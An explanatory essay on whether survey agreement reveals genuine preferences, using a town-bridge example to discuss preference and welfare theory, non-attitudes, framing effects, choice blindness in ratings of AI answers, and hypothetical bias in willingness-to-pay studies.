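# Whether a Consensus of Stated Preferences Shows What People Really Want

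## The question and the terms it depends on

Councils, companies and committees often ask people what they want and then treat broad agreement in the answers as a reason to act. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked, whether in a survey, a vote, an interview or a meeting. Moral philosophers, economists and survey researchers have studied what a preference is, whether satisfying it does a person any good, and what agreement among many people can justify, but mostly as separate questions.

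Suppose a town surveys 100 residents about a new bridge, which a local tax would pay for. Ninety say they want it. The council builds the bridge and gives the survey as its reason. That reason holds only if four inferences hold:

1. The answers express preferences. The ninety who said yes do prefer the bridge with the tax to no bridge and no tax.
2. The preferences are what the residents would want on reflection, with the relevant facts in front of them.
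3. Together the preferences form a common will, so that "the town wants a bridge" means something more than "many people in the town said yes".
4. Acting on that will is legitimate or just. It is legitimate if the council has the moral standing to impose the bridge and the tax on everyone, including the ten who did not say yes. It is just if the result gives people what they are owed, whoever approves of it.

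Any of these can fail while the ones before it hold. A resident may sincerely prefer the bridge because she thinks the tax is $40 a year when it is $400. Ninety well-informed residents may all want a bridge, but each in a different place. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes a proof that collective decisions cannot in general rest on a common preference. And a town that agrees on everything may still run the approach road through a settlement whose people it never asked.

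### Preferences, wants, tastes and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) that preferences, unlike wants, rank alternatives. A resident can want a new bridge, lower taxes and an untouched riverbank without being inconsistent. Her preferences determine which of these she would give up if she couldn't have them all.

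So asking "Do you want a new bridge?" records wants rather than preferences, unless people are also told what they would be giving up. Even an explicit comparison can be ambiguous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean a dog in place of a cat or, if she already has a cat, a dog as well. A resident who prefers the bridge to nothing, but would prefer a ferry, still counts among the ninety.

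On Hausman's account a preference is also total, meaning that it takes in everything the person regards as relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. It can therefore reflect both what the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), called tastes and what he called values. A person's tastes are their ranking of the possible states of society by what they would directly consume in each. Their values are their ranking after they have added general standards, such as fairness. For example, a commuter who says yes to save twenty minutes a day is reporting a taste, while a resident who never crosses the river but says yes because the people on the far bank have no clinic is reporting a value.

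Arrow did not think the line was sharp, since enjoying a neighbour's well-kept lawn is psychologically close to enjoying one's own. He also did not think any formal test could show which preferences ought to count. A man's dislike of factory smoke over his own grounds has the same form as his distaste for other people's religion on another continent. Most people would want public policy to consider the first preference and ignore the second, but that is a value judgment. The council also makes a value judgment, perhaps without noticing, when it counts the commuter and the resident concerned about the clinic as one yes each.

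### What people say and what they choose

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses when the choice has real consequences. In the simplest version, if someone picks X when Y is also available, the observer infers that the person ranks X at least as high as Y. This approach is appealing because, as Freese (2008) observes in *Preferences*, nobody can see another person's wants directly, and people are often unsure of their own and not always honest about them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping the mental state altogether, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not gone that far.

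Choices also need interpreting. Erna, a dinner guest in the same encyclopedia entry, politely declines dessert when the last apple is the only thing on offer, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices alone would suggest that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. An observer can remove the contradiction by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", but must then know what Erna cares about before inferring it from her choice.

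False beliefs are a bigger problem for inferring preferences from choices. Decancq's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (2013), a review of an earlier book by Hausman, quotes the book's example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. His actual options were death and eloping with Juliet, but his choice doesn't show that he preferred death, because he believed she was dead. To infer a preference from a choice, one needs to know what the chooser believed. Decancq, an economist, accepts the point but wonders how much it matters to colleagues whose data come from settings where beliefs hardly vary.

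It is hard to infer from residents' choices whether they want a bridge. Residents differ in what they believe about the tax, the traffic and the alternatives, and, more simply, no resident ever chooses whether the town has a bridge. Hausman objects to defining preference by choice because people would then have no preferences among outcomes that somebody else decides, and a public work is such an outcome. An observer could learn something by counting how many people now drive the long way round. But asking residents is close to the only way to find out whether they prefer a bridge with a tax to neither, so the reliability of their answers matters a great deal.

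### The smoker: preference and welfare

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and it differs from preference. A smoker can prefer, all things considered, to go on smoking even if it leaves her worse off, and she may even know that it does. Preferences can also differ from welfare without any weakness or error. Hausman imagines Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans win back the Senate while rightly believing that a Democratic Senate would be better for her.

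Writers on smoking disagree about whether a smoker's choice shows what is good for her. Resources' *Economics and Nicotine* presumes that a smoker who knows the risks has judged that the gain from inhaling outweighs the prospect of illness and a shorter life. If so, her preference is a fair guide to her welfare. Medical Xpress (2014) reported on research that rejects this view. According to that research, most smokers start in adolescence or young adulthood, before they fully understand the consequences. Established smokers continue for the immediate gratification and regret it later, and most say they want to quit.

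Both accounts fit the same smoking behavior, which illustrates a general result. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that an observer can never work out from people's choices alone what makes them better off, however many choices the observer studies and however rational the people are. The observer always needs a further assumption or another kind of data.

Saying "I want to quit" doesn't settle what a smoker prefers either, because it can mean several things. The smoker may want to quit but still rank today's cigarette above today's withdrawal symptoms. The smoker may have a preference about preferences, like the addict mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who would prefer not to prefer smoking. Or the smoker may rank quitting first and fail to act on it. A survey that found 90 per cent of smokers wanting to quit would not distinguish between these cases.

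What would make the smoker better or worse off depends on what welfare is. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) sets out philosophers' three main answers. Mental state theories define welfare as having experiences such as pleasure or happiness. Objective list theories define it as having certain goods, such as health and friendship, whether or not the person wants them. Preference satisfaction theories define it as getting what one prefers, and most of their defenders add that the preferences must be reasonably well informed.

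"Satisfaction" in that last theory means only that the preferred state of affairs comes about. The person need not feel satisfied or even hear of it. Critics object to this. In an example from Derek Parfit, which Decancq relates, someone wants an ill stranger to recover. If the stranger does recover, it is hard to see how that has made the well-wisher's life better. The resident who said yes for the sake of the clinic is in a similar position. She gets what she preferred when the bridge opens, but its only effect on her may be higher taxes.

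### Why economists rely on preferences anyway

Economists know about smokers. Many of them still measure welfare by preference, and there are reasons for it.

One is respect for people's own judgment. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, states the premises of standard welfare economics: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgments come from coherent and stable preferences, and we choose to benefit ourselves. Given those premises, an economist can ask whether a person would choose a salad or a sandwich instead of the harder question of which would make her better off. Bernheim defends the first premise by arguing that my views about my life have priority because it is my life, and that experience is private, so I know how I feel while other people can only guess. Thoma (2020) describes the resulting ideal as anti-paternalist, meaning that economists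 should not impose their own idea of a person's good and should override that person's views only to serve the interests of others.

The other reason is that nobody had a better measure. Economists once explained choices by how much pleasure each option would bring. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should study only how people rank things, because they had no accurate way to measure pleasure. A ranking needs no unit, and researchers can find it by watching people or asking them. Researchers have since learned to measure reported happiness and life satisfaction, which weakens Pareto's argument but does not eliminate it.

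Preference and welfare coincide under strong enough assumptions, as Hausman shows in *Philosophy of Economics*. If people are self-interested, they prefer A to B exactly when they believe A is better for them. If they also have perfect knowledge, their beliefs are true, so they prefer A to B exactly when A is better for them. Hausman notes that equating welfare with getting what one prefers appeals to economists partly because it keeps the problem of paternalism from arising, since overruling a preference could then never benefit the person who holds it. He thinks the view is false because people are not always self-interested and their beliefs are not always true.

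Bernheim keeps most of the deference to people's judgments but drops the assumption that they have perfect knowledge. He separates direct judgments, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. If a woman likes apples better than pears but picks the box of pears because she misremembers what is in it, only her indirect judgment about the boxes is mistaken. He thinks behavioural economics has discredited various indirect judgments but no direct ones.

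A bridge is a box in this sense. Residents care about time, money, quiet and access to a clinic. They have a strong claim to deference on how much twenty minutes a day is worth to them, but a much weaker one on whether the bridge will save twenty minutes. The argument from privacy also gives each resident authority only over how her own life feels to her, not over what would be fair to the people on the far bank. So the economists' reasons support taking the commuter's answer at face value more strongly than they support taking an answer based on values that way.

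### Three things people call consensus

The council will probably call its result a consensus, and the word covers at least three different situations.

Unanimity means that all 100 residents say yes. The town has a large majority, since ninety said yes and the other ten may have said no or had no opinion. There would be an absence of objection if the mayor described the bridge at a public meeting, asked whether anyone objected, and heard nothing. Perhaps thirty people in the room wanted the bridge, and the other seventy did not care, had not followed the explanation, or would rather not be the one to speak.

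If everyone supports a proposal, nobody objects to it, but a lack of objections does not show that anyone supports it. A 90 per cent majority shows neither unanimity nor a lack of objections. In a group of a hundred, the other ten may object as strongly as they can, for example because a proposed bridge would land where their houses stand.

A sample survey cannot establish unanimity. If 3 per cent of a large town opposed the bridge, a random sample of 100 residents would still include no opponents about one time in twenty.

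Unanimity is the most demanding of the three conditions for acting, and its drawback is that a single refusal keeps things as they are. Arrow saw no reason to limit a society to changes that injure no one, "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds". Having no bridge, for example, also suits some residents of a town better than others, though nobody surveyed them about it.

### Evidence or criterion

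The council might be citing its ninety residents' agreement as evidence of something else, for instance that the bridge will make life in the town better. Or it might mean that their agreement is what makes building the bridge the right decision, in which case the agreement is a criterion.

Philosophers of economics have argued over the same distinction for a single person. According to preference satisfaction theories, getting what one prefers constitutes welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, hold that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and good evidence only when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hausman's later book draws a comparison with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates says that the gods love what is holy because it is holy, and that their love does not make it holy. Likewise,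 he says, well-informed and self-interested people prefer a thing because it is good for them.

This lets economists keep using preferences without first settling what welfare is. But Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that somebody still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, adds that the evidential view supports preferences no more than any other measure of well-being, so it gives policy-makers no guidance when the measures disagree. Both objections seem right, and both apply to the town. A council that offers its survey as evidence has to be ready to compare it with traffic counts and accident records, and to explain why the survey should take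 priority if they conflict.

Arrow's paper suggests a test for telling the two readings apart for a whole society, which is whether the right ranking of the options would change if people's values changed. Anyone who answers that it never would believes in a social good that exists independently of people's desires. Arrow associated this view, which had served to justify government by elites, with Plato. Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians instead derived the social good from the good of individuals, which they identified with what individuals desire.

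Suppose sixty of the ninety residents change their minds, while the river, the traffic and the costs stay the same. If the survey was evidence that the bridge was a good idea, the council has lost its best evidence, but the bridge may be as good an idea as before. If agreement was the criterion for the right decision, the right decision has changed. The case doesn't separate the two perfectly, because part of what makes a bridge good for people is that they like having it.

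The two readings also differ on whether a prediction could replace the survey. If the survey is evidence, a model that predicted the benefits of the bridge more accurately than residents do would make asking them unnecessary. But if the survey is the criterion, even a perfect forecast of how people would vote could not replace it, because they would not actually have voted.

The ten residents who did not say yes matter more when agreement is used to justify the tax than when it is used as evidence that the bridge is worth having. Ninety yeses out of 100 are nearly as good as 100 for showing that the bridge is worth having. But if agreement is supposed to justify the tax, it has to include those ten, because nobody needs to justify a tax to people who asked for it. Even if the council is right that the bridge will benefit all 100 residents, it still has to explain to those ten why it may tax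 them.

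## Whether people hold a preference before they are asked

Some residents who said yes to the bridge may not have thought about it until the survey arrived. They may then have worked out a preference on the spot, or ticked a box to be polite. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. If many of the council's ninety yeses are non-attitudes, its first inference, from answers to preferences, fails.

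### Thirteen people in twenty

The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews with American voters. Interviewers had asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen a side by tossing a coin.

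Many voters changed their answers, yet the totals on each side hardly moved. Converse found it implausible that so many real changes of opinion had cancelled out almost exactly, according to *Nonattitudes*, Smith's (1981) review of this research. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should also have shifted more over four years than over two, and typically they hadn't.

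Converse proposed instead that each question divides people into those who hold a fixed opinion and always give it, and those who answer at random. If a share *h* of the public holds a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is *h* + (1 − *h*)/2, because half of those answering at random repeat their answer by chance. Setting this equal to thirteen in twenty, or 65 per cent, makes *h* 30 per cent and leaves 70 per cent answering at random.

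The third interview tests this. Anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be a coin-tosser, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. Out of every hundred voters, the people who gave the same answer twice include 30 with opinions and 35 coin-tossers who repeated their answer by chance, so about 73 per cent of this group should give the same answer again. Converse found that this kind of model fit almost perfectly on one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, where he estimated that around 80 per cent of people had no opinion. The fit was rougher on the other questions, which he attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

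Other researchers blamed the questions. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded that most of the error came from the wording. A voter with a settled but moderate view of foreign aid might answer a vague question differently from one year to the next. Converse replied that the same team's questions on other subjects had produced stable answers, and that politicians' answers to similar questions were quite consistent with one another. Smith points out that Converse had no repeat interviews with those American politicians, and that they were often asked different questions from the public.

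Smith thinks people fall on a continuum from having no opinion, through weak and unstructured opinions, to firm ones. That seems a better description than two groups, but it doesn't make a single answer reliable. One interview was a poor guide to which side a voter would take two years later, whether because the voter had no view or because a vague question distorted it.

### Opinions about laws that never existed

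Researchers can avoid the dispute about wording by asking about something on which nobody could already have an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati invented a "Public Affairs Act of 1975" and asked a sample of people in the Cincinnati area about it. A third took a side. HuffPost's *Beware* reports that between 20 and 40 per cent of people gave an opinion across a series of surveys on invented or unknown laws.

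The interviewers in those surveys accepted "don't know" but did not offer it. When Bishop and colleagues let people say they hadn't thought much about the issue, the share with an opinion on the Act fell from 24 per cent to 4 per cent in one experiment.

Sturgis and Smith (2010) ran a British version, described in *Fictitious issues revisited*, in which a significant minority gave opinions on policy issues that did not exist. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, put the figure at 10 to 15 per cent. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. Perhaps they found it awkward to admit ignorance just after saying they were interested. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion.

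The polling company YouGov later repeated Bishop's question online. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 18 per cent of respondents in Britain gave an opinion, 9 per cent for repeal and 9 per cent against. In the United States, 15 per cent gave an opinion and the other 85 per cent chose "unsure", an option shown on the screen.

Most people decline to judge an invented law if declining is easy. Making it easy to decline also leads more people to do so on real topics. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American study, 4.7 per cent of people said they didn't know where they stood between liberal and conservative. When interviewers mentioned "don't know" as a possible answer, 22.4 per cent chose it. A council that offers only "yes" and "no" will probably get some yeses from people who would have chosen "don't know" if it had been offered.

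Some people who tick "don't know" do have views. Smith finds that in the American election studies of 1956 and 1960, between a third and two-fifths of those who took no side were torn rather than indifferent. A survey with a single "don't know" box puts a resident who has thought hard about the bridge and can't decide in the same group as one who has never heard of it.

Ignorance of the facts does not prove that someone has no preference, either. Gallup found that 96 per cent of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, while only 3 per cent knew that it was unbalanced and roughly by how much. But Smith notes that a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage on principle without knowing the current rate. A resident may likewise object to any new road across the river, whatever it costs.

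### Guessing what the question means

People who give an opinion on an invented law may be guessing what it does and judging that, rather than answering at random. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about two real but very obscure bills, between 26 and 31 per cent gave an opinion. One of the bills, the Monetary Control Act, was about bank regulation, but many of its supporters seem to have assumed from its name that it would control inflation, and supported it for that reason.

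YouGov's experiments show that naming a party or politician can be enough to give a question meaning. When the question named neither, 12 per cent of Labour voters supported repealing the Public Affairs Act and 11 per cent opposed it. Opposition rose to 24 per cent among Labour voters who were told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal. Among those told that some Labour politicians wanted it, support rose to 19 per cent and opposition fell to 4 per cent. These are small groups, but the American results were more pronounced. When the question attributed the idea to President Obama, 39 per cent of Republicans disagreed with it, compared with 3 per cent of Democrats.

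Those Republicans were expressing a real attitude toward Obama. Residents could likewise say yes to the mayor's bridge because they like the mayor.

Andersen and colleagues doubt that people put much thought into these guesses. They asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their opinion of fourteen organisations, six of which did not exist, was mostly positive or mostly negative. Half the participants saw a "don't know" box. The rest could only skip the question, and nobody had told them they could. Of those without the box, 69 per cent had a positive opinion of the invented "Environmental Court" and 17 per cent a negative one. For the "German Nuclear Forum", 33 per cent were positive and 33 per cent negative. They most often skipped the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name gives no hint of what it does.

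People were reacting to the names, since neither random answering nor a general habit of being agreeable can explain why a court for the environment does so much better than a forum for nuclear power. They took about three seconds on average, and the faster answers were slightly more likely to be opinions. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people guess a meaning at a glance, with little of the careful deliberation earlier writers imagined. The timing evidence is not strong, because people without a "don't know" box may have needed longer to find out how to skip.

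The same effect can occur with real laws if few people know what is in them. When Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, changed the wording and answer options of questions about the USA Patriot Act, reported opinion of it varied greatly. They warn that pollsters who ask about such little-known laws may be manufacturing public opinion when they mean to measure it.

### Preferences people form while answering

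A resident who has never considered the bridge can still form a preference about it while answering a question, out of whatever the question brings to mind. This is called a constructed preference. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* that many preferences are constructed, citing evidence that people often give systematically different answers when a question is asked in two equivalent ways.

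*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports experiments in which people chose between two bets and later put a price on each one separately. One bet offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other offered a smaller chance of a bigger win. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had done this. His safer bet gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise he lost 100. His riskier bet gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, about 386 and 385 points. He chose the safer bet all three times. But he priced it at 400 points each time, and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550.

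Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward. A large prize therefore pulls the price up, whereas in a direct choice the odds carry more weight. Some participants played their bets for real, so imaginary stakes are not the whole explanation. (People do answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, which is a separate problem.)

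It is hard to say which bet the student preferred, because neither method of asking is obviously the right one and he was consistent within each.

Public decisions raise the same difficulty. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods. The consumer goods did relatively better when people stated how much they would pay for each improvement, while cleaner air did relatively better when people chose which of the two was more valuable. A council could therefore get either ranking from the same residents, depending on which question it asked.

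The amount people say they would pay can also barely change with how much they would get for it. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The first group was told this would save 2,000 birds a year, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these amounts reflected the value of the birds, the third group valued each bird at about one-ninetieth of what the first group did. A common interpretation is that people pictured a single oil-soaked bird and chose an amount based on how they felt about it.

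Critics replied that the questionnaire had also described the numbers as shares of the bird population, all of them 2 per cent or less, so a reader could reasonably have taken the three cases to be much the same. This is a fair objection to the study, but it also illustrates the general problem. If the critics are right, people's answers depended on whether they focused on the count or the percentage.

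Framing experiments describe the same options in different ways. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the first. When other participants read the same programmes described in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent chose the first, under which 400 people would die for certain.

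People whose answers change with the wording still care about saving lives and about not condemning anyone to die, and each description makes one of these concerns more vivid. It therefore goes too far to say they have no preference at all. Someone who would say yes to the bridge under three of four fair ways of asking has a weak preference for it, and a council could reasonably give that some weight. But if two equally fair wordings produce opposite majorities, the council has no basis for treating either as what the town wants.

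### Defending a choice one never made

In choice blindness experiments, the researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they turned down, then asks them to explain their choice. The original studies used photographs of faces, and people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In studies of moral and political opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

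*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people who compare answers from AI chatbots would point out that their choice had been swapped. Developers use such comparisons to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. Fifty participants each read twenty pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their selection and asked them to justify it. Participants did not point out the swap in 91 per cent of these 200 trials.

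One participant had picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus, the morning star, came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

Wu's data are evidence against concluding that 91 per cent of the preferences never existed. In about a third of the swapped trials, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked, so they had kept something of their first choice. In about a fifth, they gave reasons that fitted only the swapped answer. Most of the remaining justifications were too vague to link to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Two-fifths of the participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine described it afterwards although they had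 never objected.

The design also made swaps hard to catch. The page showed one answer with no label, so participants had to remember the other. Many of the pairs may have been close to a tie, too. Participants agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A person can slightly prefer one of two similar paragraphs and forget which one a minute later.

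People's later choices after a swap are better evidence that preferences are constructed. In earlier experiments that Wu describes, people who had defended a face they did not choose tended to favour it in later choices. Reversing people's political answers in the same way shifted how they intended to vote. A resident may therefore have come up with her reasons for wanting a bridge after she ticked yes, and those reasons may have strengthened her preference.

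### The same person, asked twice

Ratings of AI answers are useful here for another reason, which is that some datasets record the same person judging the same thing more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two of them and sorted responses into four types:

- non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it;
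- constructed preferences, which shift with whatever is salient at the time;
- measurement artefacts, where the rater misread the task or wasn't paying attention;
- genuine preferences, which may still be only partly settled.

One dataset contained 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of these, 57 per cent were classed as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. Among the non-attitudes, one rater gave 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Among the constructed preferences, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could look balanced one day and evasive the next.

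These percentages describe only the contradictions, so they don't mean that 57 per cent of all ratings have no preference behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues also told the types apart largely by content, on the view that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. Someone might care how a chatbot says hello, but it would be odd to care so strongly, and in such different directions, on three occasions.

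In the other dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. More importantly, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the requests.

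Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is skewed in one direction. It is in this dataset, but the consistent raters are not necessarily the better guide. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severity alone could produce part of the pattern. Removing any large group of raters would also change some close verdicts. Still, nearly one verdict in five depended on whose answers were counted, which matters for anyone who relies on the majority.

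People answer more consistently when the question gives them more to think about. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time.

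On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone answering by coin toss six to ten times would have done so 34 to 38 per cent of the time, so most of these people had some leaning. They wavered least when nearly all the considerations favoured one patient, and more when the considerations conflicted.

Some of the wavering may have been moral learning. Many participants came to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Those reasons will also need checking, given what Wu's participants wrote about choices they had never made.

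### Whether the errors cancel out

A pollster might accept all of this and still argue that a large survey shows the group's real preference. The argument would be that random errors push some answers towards yes and others towards no, so they should cancel out.

Suppose a share *h* of the town has a preference about the bridge, and a share *p* of those people are for it. The rest have no preference, and a share *q* of them say yes anyway. The survey result will then be close to

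*hp* + (1 − *h*)*q*.

This formula does not include the number of people surveyed, so a larger sample does not change the value it gives. A larger sample only brings the survey result closer to that value, to within about 10 percentage points for 100 people and about 1 point for 10,000.

| Residents with a preference | Yes among them | Yes among the rest | Survey result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
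| 30% | 60% | 50% | 53% yes |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 47% yes |
| 30% | 40% | 70% | 61% yes |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 90% yes |

The top two rows show the case the pollster has in mind, where people without a preference split evenly. The survey still puts the larger side ahead, even though 70 per cent of the answers reflect no preference, but a 60–40 division among people who hold one comes out as 53–47. That may be good enough for a council that only wants to know which side is larger.

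In the third row, most people who have a preference oppose the bridge, but those without one tend to answer yes, so the survey shows a clear majority in favour. Surveying ten times as many people would not correct this error, and it would make the council more confident in the wrong answer.

If people without a preference split evenly, they would pull every result towards 50 per cent, and a town could reach 90 per cent only if at least 80 per cent of its residents had a preference. Near-agreement is therefore good evidence of real preferences, provided that errors are unbiased. In the last row, the errors are biased. Half the town has no preference and four-fifths of that half say yes, so only fifty of the ninety yeses come from people who want the bridge.

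A four-to-one lean is plausible. Andersen and colleagues found that 80 per cent of those who gave an opinion on the Environmental Court were positive about it, although no such court existed. "A new bridge" also sounds pleasant, so it could produce a similar lean. We can't tell from the ninety yeses alone whether they contain one, because the formula has three unknowns and the survey supplies only one number.

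### Signs of a real preference

To narrow down the unknowns, the council has to collect a different kind of evidence from the answers it already has. Ghafouri and colleagues list features that genuine preferences tend to have, such as staying stable over time, holding up when the question is reworded, and predicting what people do.

Stability is the easiest to check. The council could ask the same residents again a month later and count how many change sides, as Converse did. A switch doesn't prove that a resident had no preference the first time, since they may have read the cost estimate in between. Giving the same answer twice doesn't prove much by itself either. In Converse's model, if 30 per cent of people hold opinions and the rest answer at random, more than half of those who repeat their answer do so by chance. Stable answers can also contradict each other, as the prices and choices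 of Lichtenstein's student did.

Varying the wording would have caught the student. The council could ask half the residents whether they want the bridge, and the other half whether they would rather have the bridge or keep the $400 a year it will cost them. It could leave the mayor's name out of some questionnaires. It could also ask about a scheme that doesn't exist, and the number in favour would roughly show how far residents without a preference lean towards yes. Even an answer that holds up under all these tests may come from someone who consistently reads the question differently from everyone else.

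Behaviour is the hardest test to pass. It is also the hardest to apply to a bridge, because no resident can choose one alone. The council would have to look at who comes to the planning meeting, who signs a petition and how people vote if there is a referendum, among other things. Missing a meeting proves little, because a resident can want the bridge and still prefer to spend the evening elsewhere. But if residents who said yes are no more likely than the others to vote for the bridge when the vote also decides the tax, their answers probably did not express a preference for the bridge with the tax.

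## Whether people report the preferences they hold

Even if every resident who answers the council's survey has a preference about the bridge, a resident can report a different one. She may say yes because she gives up nothing by saying it, because her neighbours would think less of her for saying no, or because a false answer is more likely to get her what she wants. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

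### Answers that cost nothing

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say when nothing depends on their answer and what they do when something does. Economists usually measure it by asking people how much they would pay for something, finding out how much people pay when they have to hand over cash, and dividing the first average by the second. A ratio of 1.5 means that the average stated amount was 50% higher than the average amount paid.

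Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 ratios of what people say they would pay to what they actually pay. The ratios came from 28 studies and had a median of 1.35. In 2001, the economists John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies and concluded that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about three.

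Much of this disagreement comes from comparing a median with a mean. The mean ratio in Murphy and colleagues' data was 2.60, not far from three. Most of their ratios were modest, but a few very large ones raised the mean. For example, five studies with ratios of 1, 1.1, 1.35, 1.5 and 8 would have a median of 1.35 and a mean of about 2.6.

The two teams also counted different studies. List and Gallet included two ratios above 25 from a single study, which had used an open question for the hypothetical amounts and a type of auction for the real ones. Those ratios mix the effect of real money with the effect of a different procedure. Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that used the same procedure for both amounts and that asked about paying for something rather than accepting compensation for its loss.

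Later estimates are also closer to the lower figure when measured by the median. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) gathered 462 ratios from 87 studies, with a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11. For consumer goods alone, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of 21 per cent. The overstatement was larger for expensive products, perhaps because people don't have to fit a hypothetical purchase into their budget.

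The choice of ratio could decide whether the town gets its bridge. Suppose residents say they would pay $600 a year on average, and the tax is $400. Dividing $600 by 1.35 gives $444, so the bridge seems worth its cost, but dividing by three gives $200, which is less than the tax.

For a bridge, even the direction of the error is uncertain. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define the bias without assuming that people overstate, because in some fields they don't. They quote one team's observation that most studies find a substantially lower value for saved travel time from surveys than from actual travel choices. A commuter thinking mainly of her twenty minutes a day may understate what the bridge is worth to her.

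Studies that compare stated preferences with "actual" behaviour often measure that behaviour in artificial settings. Of the comparisons that Haghani and colleagues reviewed, 39 used behaviour in a laboratory or similar setting with some real consequences as the benchmark, and only 7 used behaviour that researchers had observed without influencing it.

### Surveys that put a price on nature

Hypothetical bias matters most when there are no purchases to observe. People may care about a coastline they will never visit, but no market price shows how much. Economists therefore ask people what they would pay to protect it, a method called contingent valuation.

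The method became a legal and political issue after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Researchers working for the state used a survey to estimate the loss to American households at about $2.8 billion. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration then convened a panel, co-chaired by Kenneth Arrow, to judge the method. In 1993 the panel concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. Murphy and colleagues say the panel's recommendations led to the rule of thumb that analysts should divide hypothetical amounts by two.

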